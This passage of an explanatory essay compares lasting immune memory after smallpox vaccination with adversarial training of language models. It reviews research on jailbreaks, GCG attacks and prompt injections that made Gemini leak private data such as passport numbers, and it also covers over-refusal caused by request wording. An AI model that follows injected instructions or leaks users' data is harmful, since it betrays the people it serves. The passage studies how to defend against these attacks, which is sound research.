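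The B cells then go through another round of selection. As they divide, the genes for their receptors mutate, and the cells that bind the virus most tightly are the most likely to survive. After some weeks, the remaining B cells bind the virus much more tightly than their ancestors did.

Some of them become plasma cells, which release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. An antibody that sticks to the right part of a virus can stop it from entering a cell, which immunologists call neutralisation. Most plasma cells soon die, but some settle in the bone marrow and go on producing antibodies for decades after the virus has gone. Other B cells become memory B cells, which don't release antibodies but divide rapidly and produce new plasma cells if the virus returns. T cells also leave memory cells, some of which kill infected cells while others help B cells respond.

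In a second infection, the antibodies already in the blood can bind the virus at once. If some of the virus gets past them, the body starts with many more suitable B and T cells than it had the first time, and the B cells have already been through selection. The body can still respond strongly decades later. A 2026 review, *Toward Precision Vaccinology for Mpox*, reports that one dose of a modern vaccine raised neutralising antibodies in people with old smallpox vaccinations to nearly ten times the level in people who had never had a smallpox vaccine before.

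Most of the memory cells in the blood are short-lived. Macallan, Borghans and Asquith (2017), in *Human T Cell Memory*, put the lifespan of a memory T cell at 30 to 160 days, but T-cell memory typically takes 8 to 15 years to fall by half. A clone outlasts its individual cells because they divide about as fast as they die. Macallan and colleagues compare this to storytellers passing on a tribe's history from one generation to the next. If the cells live for 100 days on average and the clone takes ten years to halve, new cells must replace about 98 of every 100 that die.

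Researchers do not fully understand what keeps these cells dividing. Other infections may stimulate them without fitting their receptors. *Antibodies Induced by Smallpox Vaccination after at Least 45 Years* (2024) reports that vaccinated people with latent tuberculosis had more antibodies and T cells against the vaccine virus than other vaccinated people. This fits the idea but does not prove it, since the two groups may have differed in other ways.

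New infections also do not seem to crowd out old memories much, even though the total number of these white blood cells changes little during adult life. Macallan and colleagues cite studies of mice, and of people with glandular fever, in which even a very large response to one virus did not greatly reduce existing memory of others.

### What blood tests found

Nearly all the measured durations come from vaccinated people. By the time laboratories could count memory cells, vaccination had long replaced variolation in the countries that did the research. Variolation infected the patient with the smallpox virus, and when the procedure worked properly, the virus spread through the body. Its protection therefore probably lasted at least as long as vaccination's, but this is an inference from how the two procedures worked.

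The evidence changed most in 2003. *Duration of antiviral immunity after smallpox vaccination*, by Hammarlund, Lewis and colleagues, reported on volunteers vaccinated up to 75 years earlier. More than 90 per cent of those vaccinated at least 25 years earlier still had substantial antibodies, T cells or both. Antibody levels stayed roughly constant for life, while the number of T cells against the vaccine virus halved every 8 to 15 years. In the same year, Shane Crotty and colleagues published the first direct count of memory B cells against that virus. After vaccination, the number of these cells fell to about a tenth of its peak, then held steady for more than 50 years.

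A steady half-life can still remove most of what was there. If $h$ is the half-life in years, the share of T cells left after $t$ years is

$$\frac{N(t)}{N(0)} = 2^{-t/h}.$$

After 50 years, about 1 per cent of the T cells remain if their half-life is 8 years, and 10 per cent if it is 15. After 75 years, between 0.15 and 3 per cent remain. If protection depended entirely on the number of T cells, it should have become much weaker within a lifetime. Slifka, who led the 2003 study, thinks the lasting protection against death suggests that antibodies matter more. In mice, too, a strong antibody response can protect against the vaccine virus without memory T cells, although T cells can partly make up for missing antibodies.

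Davis, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Immunity to MPXV in Older People*, tested 23 people aged 79 to 94 for immune responses to mpox, a disease caused by a relative of the smallpox virus. The participants had been vaccinated against smallpox as children, about 70 to 80 years earlier. All 23 had antibodies that bound the mpox virus, and in a neutralisation test, serum from 18 of them blocked at least half of the virus. All 23 also had detectable T-cell responses, which tended to be weaker in people over ninety. Davis and colleagues detected the T cells without first multiplying them in the laboratory, which some earlier researchers had needed to do.

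The study's sample was small and consisted of people well enough to live independently. The participants reported their own vaccinations, and the researchers could not rule out that some had been exposed to smallpox afterwards. The comparison group was only two unvaccinated people, both much younger. The study is good evidence that immune memory can last 80 years, but weaker evidence of how many vaccinated people still have it.

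Much lower figures came from China. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Immunity from Smallpox Vaccination and Possible Protection from Mpox, China*, tested 478 people born before 1980 and found neutralising antibodies in only 28.7 per cent. They also tested 35 of these people for memory cells, and found memory B cells in 25 and memory T cells in 23. Of the 28 who had no detectable neutralising antibodies, 19 still had memory T cells, so testing for antibodies alone would have missed much of the remaining immune memory.

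The Australian study used a stricter test. Laboratories commonly measure neutralising antibodies by diluting serum until it stops blocking the virus. Costantino and colleagues counted only people whose serum still blocked the virus when diluted 32 times (a titre of 1:32). Among people who gave blood in New South Wales in 2003, none of those under 30 reached this level, compared with 9 per cent of those in their thirties, about 24 per cent of those in their forties and 48 per cent of those aged 50 or more.

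Neither research team knew who had been vaccinated, so a low figure could mean that protection had faded or that many people had never had any. Lack of vaccination explains much of the Australian result, because the country never had universal vaccination. Costantino and colleagues estimate that only about 30 per cent of Sydney residents born before 1980 were vaccinated. Among all donors aged 30 and over, about 30 per cent also reached the 1:32 level. The match may be partly luck, but it leaves little reason to think that most vaccinated Australians had lost their antibodies.

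Waning alone also does not explain the pattern by age well. In both countries, antibodies were most common among the oldest people, who had probably been vaccinated longest ago. They may have had more doses or, in China, been exposed to smallpox itself. Davis and colleagues suggest that the vaccine strain may also matter, because China and Britain used different strains.

### Infection, illness and death

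The 1:32 level comes from a study in the early 1970s of people who had been in contact with smallpox patients. None of the 127 people at or above it caught the disease, compared with three of the 15 below it. The other 12 stayed well, so people could fall below the level and still have some protection. All the contacts were also vaccinated again when they were tested, which may have helped to keep them healthy. Slifka thinks about half of people vaccinated long ago stay above 1:32 for life. *Mpox Virus*, a 2023 review, similarly states that only half had enough neutralising antibody after 20 years.

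D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, was not persuaded by such evidence. CIDRAP News' *Researcher defends view that smallpox shot may give lasting protection* (2003) reports his dispute with Slifka. Henderson argued that protection began to fade after 5 to 10 years, and that nobody knew what level of antibodies was enough to protect someone. The study behind the 1:32 level included only three cases of smallpox, and a second study that supported a similar level included six. Slifka replied that he could find no study in which protection disappeared completely within 10 years, and many in which it lasted for decades.

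Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate protection from infection, from illness and from death. Protection from infection, which means that the virus never establishes itself, was the least complete, and many vaccinated people who seemed to have resisted the virus had caught it without noticing. Across ten studies of vaccinated people who shared a household with a smallpox patient, only about 4 per cent fell ill. But when researchers took throat samples from such contacts, they found live virus in about 10 per cent, most of whom had no symptoms. In another study, about half of the vaccinated contacts who stayed well had signs of a recent infection in their blood.

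Protection from illness lasted longer, but it faded too. Slifka cites early twentieth-century records in which smallpox symptoms were worse the longer ago the patient had been vaccinated. Protection from death lasted longest. A 1972 study found that smallpox killed 11 per cent of patients who had last been vaccinated at least 11 years earlier. Slifka put the figure at 6 to 7 per cent after leaving out people who had already been in hospital for other reasons. Among unvaccinated patients, smallpox killed 20 to 30 per cent. These figures leave out everyone whom vaccination had kept from becoming ill.

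Henderson objected that 473 of the 561 patients in the 1972 study had been vaccinated. How much this objection matters depends on how many people around them had also been vaccinated. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people exposed to smallpox are vaccinated, and that everyone without protection falls ill. If vaccination prevents four cases in five, there will be 19 cases among the vaccinated and five among the rest. Vaccinated people will make up 79 per cent of the patients, even though vaccination has worked well.

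The differences follow from what each kind of protection requires. Preventing infection takes enough antibody in the right place when the virus arrives. Memory cells can prevent severe illness if they multiply before the virus has done much damage. Smallpox symptoms took 7 to 19 days to appear after exposure, which gave memory cells time to respond. Even a first vaccination could prevent death if given soon enough afterward.

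Henderson was right that old vaccinations did not make a population safe from an outbreak, and Slifka argued more convincingly that they would save many lives. They could also slow the spread. Slifka quoted the standard history of smallpox eradication, co-written by Henderson, which reported that patients with the milder illness common after vaccination were only a quarter as likely to infect others in their household.

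### Why vaccinated people needed another dose

The first vaccinators had little chance to notice a slow loss of protection. William Woodville, physician to London's Smallpox Hospital, told the 1802 committee that he had vaccinated 7,500 people and then variolated about half of them, none of whom developed smallpox. Forbes got the same result in people he tested between six months and five years after vaccination. These were thorough tests of whether vaccination worked, but they were done too early to show whether protection would last twenty years. Some witnesses nevertheless called it permanent.

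Jenner did not think vaccination always gave complete protection. In a letter of 1806, which Bell quotes, he wrote that protection depended on how perfectly the sore had developed, and that anyone who caught smallpox after an imperfect vaccination would have a correspondingly milder case. But he supposed that a good vaccination protected as well as having had smallpox. Bell, writing after fifty years of experience, considered this a mistake.

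Doctors therefore began to revaccinate people. As vaccination made smallpox rarer, it probably removed some of the silent infections that had helped to renew immunity, so a second dose had to renew it instead. Vaccination was safe enough to repeat even for people who mostly still had some protection. In the twentieth century, the vaccine killed only about one recipient in a million.

How often to repeat vaccination depends on whether the aim is to prevent infection or death. Costantino and colleagues note that smallpox guidelines assume protection lasts three to five years, although 16 studies of past outbreaks consistently found that it lasted more than 20. The shorter interval makes sense for a nurse about to enter a smallpox ward, who needs the best available protection against infection, but it greatly understates how long vaccination reduced the risk of death.

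### Why smallpox was a favourable case

The parts of the smallpox virus that antibodies recognize changed very little, so long-lived immune memory remained useful. Poxviruses store their genes in DNA and copy them fairly accurately, while influenza viruses store theirs in RNA and make far more copying errors. Vaccines based on close relatives of smallpox still worked in the 1970s, almost two centuries after Jenner vaccinated James Phipps. The virus did vary in how dangerous it was. A mild form that reached New South Wales in 1913 killed only four of 2,398 patients. But the same vaccines worked against both the mild and the deadly forms.

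The size of the virus also made it difficult for smallpox to escape immunity. Gieryńska and colleagues describe two forms of poxvirus particle, one with about 20 proteins in its outer membrane and another with an additional membrane that contains about nine different proteins. The immune system can respond to many of these proteins at once, so if a mutation altered one, antibodies against the others would still work.

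Related poxviruses share many of these antigens, which is why cowpox protected people against smallpox and why smallpox vaccines also protect against mpox. *Efficacy of smallpox vaccines against Mpox infections in humans* (Christodoulidou and Mabbott, 2023) reviews a study from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of people who had been in close contact with mpox patients between 1981 and 1986. Mpox developed in 54 of 723 unvaccinated contacts (7.5 per cent) but in only 15 of 1,555 who had received a smallpox vaccine (1 per cent), a reduction of 87 per cent. However, according to *Toward Precision Vaccinology for Mpox*, antibodies neutralise a related virus less well the more its antigens differ from those of the vaccine.

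Smallpox also infected only humans, so once vaccination had stopped the virus from spreading between people, it could not return from an animal population.

Other viruses show that much of this was luck. Four coronaviruses, NL63, 229E, OC43 and HKU1, cause ordinary colds (*Estimating the duration of seropositivity of human seasonal coronaviruses using seroprevalence studies*, 2021). People catch them repeatedly, usually within a year or two. A 2021 review, *Waning antibody responses in COVID-19*, reports reinfections after as little as six months. For NL63, researchers compared the strains from successive infections and found no genetic difference, so escape does not explain these reinfections. Either protection had waned or it had never been strong enough to prevent infection.

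A cold virus can multiply in the nose and throat and cause symptoms within days, so memory cells have much less time to respond than they did with smallpox. They may still limit the illness. *Influenza-like illness symptoms due to endemic human coronavirus reinfections* (2024) followed healthy men for up to 17 years and found that a longer gap between infections did not make the next one worse. But these viruses usually cause mild illness in healthy adults anyway, so the study could not show how well memory would protect them from a dangerous virus.

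Waning and escape can also happen together, as they did with the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. Marcotte, Piralla and colleagues (2022), in *Immunity to SARS-CoV-2 up to 15 months after infection*, studied patients, most of whom had caught an early strain in 2020. Their ability to neutralise that strain fell by about half in the first six months and then levelled off. Every patient tested between 6 and 15 months after infection still had memory B cells. But blood taken 9 to 15 months after infection had only about an eighth of the neutralising titre against the newer Beta and Delta variants that it had against the early strain. In these patients, changes in the virus had weakened the antibodies' effect more than time had.

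## How does training on attacks make a model more robust?

The body needs no outside help to select the immune cells that fit a virus, but somebody has to produce the attacks on a model and train it on them. Researchers first worked out how to do this for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes.

### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered pictures of handwritten digits by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increased the classifier's error. People could still read the digits, but one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of them. A network of the same kind trained on both ordinary and altered digits misclassified 17.9 per cent of the altered ones.

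Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of such training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, and $D$ the source of the examples. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model with weights $\theta$ is. $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. The inner part finds the permitted change that increases the loss most for each input. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

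Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the training program alternates between the two parts:

1. It takes a small batch of examples.
2. For each one, it starts from a random permitted change and improves it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step leads outside $S$, it moves back to the nearest permitted change.
3. It shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the attacked examples.
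4. It discards those attacks and repeats the process on the next batch with the new weights.

The last step matters because an attack that worked against yesterday's weights may fail against today's, and a new one may have opened up.

For example, a classifier might multiply its two inputs by the weights (2, −1), add the results, and answer +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The input (1, 0.5), whose correct label is +1, gives a total of 1.5. This is its margin, the amount by which the classifier is right. An attacker who can change each input by at most $e$ does the most damage by lowering the first by $e$, which reduces the margin by $2e$, and raising the second by $e$, which reduces it by another $e$. The margin is then $1.5-3e$, so the classifier is still correct when $e$ is 0.3 (a margin of 0.6) but wrong when $e$ is 0.6 (a margin of −0.3).

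In general, the worst change reduces the margin by $e$ times the sum of the sizes of the weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, and even a small picture of a digit has 784 pixels, so changes that hardly matter individually can add up to a wrong answer. Random changes mostly cancel out, and networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise instead of attacks still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of attacked digits.

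Suppose the classifier trains on the attack with $e=0.6$, which turns the input into (0.4, 1.1). A training step for a linear classifier adds some fraction of this input to the weights. Adding half of it gives weights of (2.2, −0.45). The margin on the original input rises to 1.975, and the worst change of 0.6 reduces it by only 1.59, leaving 0.385. The classifier withstands the attack, mostly because it relies much less on the second component of the input.

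The model still fails if $e$ is 0.8. It also fails if the attacker changes only the first input, lowering it by 1. The training covered changes of up to 0.6 in each input, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to larger ones.

The same limit appeared in real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. It classified 98.8 per cent of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3 per cent under their strongest attack, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the changes went a little beyond 0.3. Making $S$ as large as possible would not solve this, because an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half the scale can turn any picture uniformly grey, which leaves the classifier with no right answer.

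The attacks used in training also have to be strong. Networks trained on large single-step attacks learned to handle those attacks, but had no resistance to attacks built up over many steps. The network must be big enough too. When trained on strong attacks, the smallest networks learned only to give the same answer for every picture. On colour photographs, a harder task than digits, the best network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered photographs and 45.8 per cent of attacked ones.

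### Why text is harder

The program can improve an attack on an image in small steps, for example by making a pixel one per cent brighter. Text has no intermediate values between two tokens, so the program has to try out whole replacements. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a request and can choose each from 100,000, there are $10^{100}$ possible endings.

One well-known attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to shortlist promising replacements and then tests them. The resulting ending often looks like gibberish. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single GCG attack can require hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. To save time, a program called R2D2 trained a model on GCG attacks but updated each attack only occasionally. Xhonneux and colleagues credit R2D2 as the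 first adversarial training that made a language model more robust to a variety of attacks.

For text, it is also unclear which changes belong in $S$, and faster computers would not settle this. A small enough change to a picture leaves its correct label the same. But adding the single word "not" can reverse a request, while translating the whole request into Welsh preserves its meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that developers of language models have a different goal, which is for the model never to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. $S$ is then the set of all possible prompts, and training can cover only a tiny sample of them.

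### Teaching by example and by reward

In the simplest approach, supervised training, the developer trains the model on attacks paired with written refusals. The developer also includes harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so that the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

What the model learns from these pairs depends on what the attacks have in common, which may not be what the developer intended. Collections of harmful requests contain many commands beginning "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when asked in that style, but would explain how to build a bomb if the request began "Could you please". Their own models also responded to the style of a request, so the training had partly taught the models to refuse requests because of how they were worded.

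Another weakness of a stored collection of attacks is that it stays the same while the model's weights change. The loop for images avoids this by making new attacks for each batch, and reinforcement learning can do something similar with text. The model produces several answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal answer, but the grader must be reliable, or the model may learn to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

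OpenAI researchers used this method to teach a model whose instructions to follow when they conflict. They ranked the company's rules first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's, and last any text from a tool such as a web search, so a prompt injection on a web page has the least authority. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only as far as it is compatible with the higher ones.

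*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on tasks that each contain a simple trusted instruction, such as to answer in a particular data format or keep a PIN secret, and a gap for an attack. A second language model, without safety training, writes a message for the gap, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and uses the result to rewrite it. After a limited number of tries, the last message goes into the task. A short program then checks whether the answer from the model being trained obeys the trusted instruction.

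A model that resists the attack therefore still fails if it doesn't do the task. If the instruction is to use a data format, a refusal written as an ordinary sentence fails. In some tasks, the attacker has reworded a harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. In one of these, the model sees a password and a statement that the password is not confidential.

Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a simple program can't judge them reliably. Unlike in self-play, the attacker model did not learn, but its attacks grew harder because it tested them on a model that kept improving. After the training, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini withstood 88.2 per cent of attacks by human red-teamers, up from 63.8 per cent. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* used reinforcement learning on similar conflicts and cut the success rates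 of jailbreaks and prompt injections by up to 20 percentage points.

### Attacks that nobody could type

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search over words by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before processing it. Unlike a token, an embedding can be changed slightly. In continuous adversarial training, the program adds small amounts to the embeddings of a harmful request, choosing them in ten steps to make a particular harmful answer as likely as possible. The altered embeddings usually match no real word, so no user could send this attack, but finding it takes a small fraction of the computing that GCG needs.

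With $\delta$ now standing for the additions to the embeddings, $y$ for a refusal and $\hat y$ for the harmful answer, the weights then move to reduce

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta).$$

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Training on these two terms alone could make the model refuse everything. To prevent this, one version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations, and another limits how far the model's answers can drift from the original model's.

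The second version gave the clearest result. Before training, GCG succeeded on 25 per cent of harmful requests to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Two other methods, which automatically write readable jailbreaks, succeeded on 12.5 and 40 per cent. After training, all three rates were zero, but the test had only 40 requests, so each true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. With the first version, one of the readable attacks still succeeded on 40 per cent.

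*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training on altered embeddings that match no real text can help against real attacks. For a much simplified model, it derives an upper limit on the error that attacks in ordinary tokens can cause, and this limit falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger. Real attacks may push the embeddings in directions that the training has already covered.

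Latent adversarial training alters a model's activations instead of its input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes and passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested the method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They reasoned that inner layers represent broad concepts more than exact wording, so a change there might trigger a failure that would be extremely hard to trigger by rewording the prompt. Their attacks raised the loss without aiming at any particular bad answer. Training on these attacks usually worked better than training on input attacks, but the results depended heavily on which layer they altered, and they did not test jailbreaks.

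Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer and altered four layers at once. They combined this with attacks on the embeddings and with refusal training, in which the model practised refusing plain harmful requests. They also trained a model on the refusals alone, which makes it possible to see how much the attacks added. These are the success rates against Llama 3, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta:

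| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many faked examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| A second model that rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Refusal training produced most of the improvement in the first three rows, and adding attacks to the training at least halved the remaining attack success rate. In the last row, refusal training alone seems to have raised the success rate, and only the model that had also trained on attacks improved. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the automatic judge sometimes counted harmless answers as successful attacks, so the true rates may be lower. They could still jailbreak the final model by hand.

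Xhonneux and colleagues found that practice in refusing helped less. When they repeated their training on a small Google model without attacks, the model became no more robust. The studies used different models and data, so it is hard to say why the results differ. But in each study, the model trained on attacks did better than the one trained without them.

### Covering more kinds of attack

Later work has focused on how few prompts training covers. Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fall short. The program may not find the worst change near a given prompt, or the developer may have no prompts for whole kinds of ordinary phrasing. Continuous and latent training mainly address the first problem, so a model can withstand every small change to "How do I pick a lock?" and still answer when someone asks how people picked locks in the past.

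They filled the gaps with a diffusion language model, which can generate any part of a text, not only continue it. Given a harmful answer, it writes prompts that could plausibly have led to that answer. For each harmful request in their training set, they generated 1,000 such prompts, kept the 16 that worked best, and trained the target model on these together with continuous attacks. Using 16 prompts per request instead of one cut the success rate of diffusion-written attacks on Llama 3 from 54 to 22 per cent. Training on 16 prompts that rarely worked protected the model less than training on a single effective one.

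Neither half of the method was enough alone. After training on diffusion-written prompts without continuous attacks, an attack that resubmits a request with random changes still succeeded on 88 per cent of requests. After continuous training on the usual prompts, that attack never succeeded, but diffusion-written prompts succeeded on 88 per cent. After training that combined the two, at least one of the five attacks tested still succeeded on 36 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because the most successful of the five attacks used prompts generated by the same method as the training prompts.

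Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the continuous attacks but give more weight to the examples the model handles worst. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, return to attacks on the model's activations. They argue that earlier latent attacks mostly pushed the model into one kind of failure, plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or a change of language.

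Their program searches simultaneously for many changes to an early layer that shift a later layer strongly and in different directions. It scores a set of shifts by their nuclear norm, which is large when the shifts are long and close to right angles to each other. Two shifts of length 1 score about 1.4 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The program had no list of failure types to look for, but some of the changes it found made the model answer in role-play, some in code and some in other languages. The model was then trained to refuse under all of these changes.

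To test whether variety caused the gain, Chen and colleagues trained four copies of one model. The copy trained to refuse without attacks fitted its training data best and was the least robust. A copy trained against a single attack direction was somewhat more robust. The other two copies, one trained against all 512 directions and one against only the 64 least alike, were the most robust, and about equally so. Part of the test used those same 512 directions, which gave these two copies an advantage, but a separate score for harmful answers showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even their varied attacks only shift the model's activations in straight lines and keep them close to their normal values.

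## Does robustness carry over to attacks the model has not seen?

Cowpox protects against smallpox because of what the two viruses have in common. A model's protection against a new attack likewise depends on what that attack shares with the attacks used in training. An attack can be new in its subject or its technique. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for poison recipes disguised as scenes from a play. A request for help with a burglary in the same disguise changes only the subject, while asking for the poison recipe in the form of a computer program changes the technique.

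Tests of carry-over also differ in how much they let the attacker adapt. In a fixed test, the tester collects the attacks beforehand and runs them unchanged, while in an adaptive test the attacker can keep adjusting them to the trained model. A model that resists almost all the attacks in a fixed test can still fail against almost all of them in an adaptive test.

### New requests and new tools

Xu and colleagues found that some recent models resisted jailbreaks much better than older ones on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests. HarmBench had been public since early 2024, so the developers of the recent models might have trained on it. To see how much of the improvement this could explain, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench and attacked them with 13 jailbreak methods. They then repeated the attacks with new requests, which they had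 checked for overlap with HarmBench in wording and meaning. The test was partly adaptive because several of the methods rewrite the prompt after a refusal, but nobody had designed them to defeat this particular training.

The fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on the new requests, so nearly all of the improvement seems to have carried over. However, the second figure may reflect a copying error, because the 13 success rates published for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench. For Mistral alone, the average success rate fell by 35 points on HarmBench but only about 20 on the new requests.

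Mistral's results also depended heavily on the attack. Fine-tuning cut the success rates of three of the strongest attacks by 15 to 27 percentage points on HarmBench, but they still succeeded on 84 to 92 per cent of the new requests, almost as often as before. The success rates of two weaker attacks, one that makes small random edits to the text and one that uses a cipher, fell from nearly half to 2 per cent or less. The model's added resistance to strong attacks may therefore have come mainly from learning to recognise particular harmful requests. Xu and colleagues describe the training only as fine-tuning on HarmBench, so it is unclear whether the training included any disguised requests.

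The fine-tuned models also remained less robust than two newer models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded on average 32.1 per cent of the time against the fine-tuned models and 19.8 per cent against the newer pair. Exposure to the benchmark could therefore explain only part of the newer models' advantage. Being recent did not by itself make a model robust, since the same attacks succeeded about 62 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B.

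Google DeepMind tested whether robustness carries over to new tools. Its Gemini models can read a user's email or calendar and act on what they find. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated many thousands of prompt injections that got Gemini to leak private information, such as a passport number. To get good answers to train on, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and with reinforcement learning.

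The first test used a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, with injections optimised against the earlier Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that the adversarial training had not covered. The injections succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent against Gemini 2.5.

### When the attacker adapts

Shi and colleagues then ran three automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself. In TAP, a second language model writes injections, then keeps and rewrites the promising ones. The actor-critic method trains a model to write injections, and beam search builds strings of random-looking tokens. Each attack had to find a single injection that worked in many users' conversations. Gemini's training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

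| Attack | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Resistance to random-looking strings carried over fully to the calendar tool, but resistance to readable injections carried over only partly. TAP worked almost as well on the calendar as it had before. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had used only the fixed test.

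Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in much more than adversarial training, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and Shi and colleagues had noticed before that models that are better at following instructions can be easier to hijack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. The training may therefore have helped more than these figures suggest. But Shi and colleagues tested the models with the same three attack methods they had used to produce the training examples. Even the good results show only that robustness carried over to new injections and a new tool. They don't show whether it carries over to new techniques.

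For the calendar tool, a warning in the prompt lowered TAP's success rate far more than the training did. When Shi and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 not to expose private information, the rate fell from 100 to 10.8 per cent. With the same warning, it was 6.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Such a warning can get in the way when the user wants to share something private, which is one reason to want a model that can recognise such cases by itself.

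Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) acknowledges that no model is "completely immune" and says the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. One measure of expense is the number of queries an attack needs, which did not rise consistently from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. For TAP's best calendar injection, the number fell from 4,320 to 2,160, while for the actor-critic attack on the email tool it rose from 540 to 1,560.

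Other defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Training the activations instead of the answer

Some training has held up much better against adaptive attackers. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their method pairs a plain harmful request with the same request disguised by a jailbreak. The original model refuses the plain request, so the training makes the model process the disguised request the way the original model processes the plain one.

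The two prompts have no wording in common except a few tokens at the very end, usually about six, which close the user's message and open the model's reply. When the model reaches them, it has processed the whole request but has not started to reason or answer. Let $h_\theta(p)[\ell,t]$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ for the prompt $p$, with $\theta$ the weights in training and $\theta_0$ the original ones. The training reduces

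$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|\,h_\theta(p_{\text{disguised}})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\,\big\|^2,$$

where $t$ runs over the shared tokens and $\ell$ over all layers. Nobody has to write a refusal. If the activations end up close to those for the plain request, the refusal should follow.

Shah and colleagues compared this with a version that works on the output, which uses the same pairs but trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the plain request. They trained each model on only about 100 pairs and 100 harmless instructions.

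For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacker from scratch against each defended model. The attacker was a language model that earned a reward when its jailbreak worked. It had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and a single success counted as breaking that request. Shah and colleagues also adapted both kinds of training to prompt injection, where a second, smaller attacker tried to make the model begin its reply with "Hacked!" and had eight attempts at each task. Before training, the attackers succeeded on 88 to 100 per cent of requests or tasks, depending on the model. Afterwards they succeeded at these rates:

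| Model | Jailbreaks, trained on answers | Jailbreaks, trained on activations | Injections, trained on answers | Injections, trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 0% | 94% | 59% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36% | 14% | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1% | 1% | 57% | 37% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 15% | 0% | 43% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 57% | 33% | 98% | 96% |

On Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak attacker's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. Given the number of requests, the true rate could still be as high as 4 per cent, but this is a strong result from so few training examples. However, the attacker started from jailbreaks written in the same style as those used in training. It could move away from that style, but it may not have moved far.

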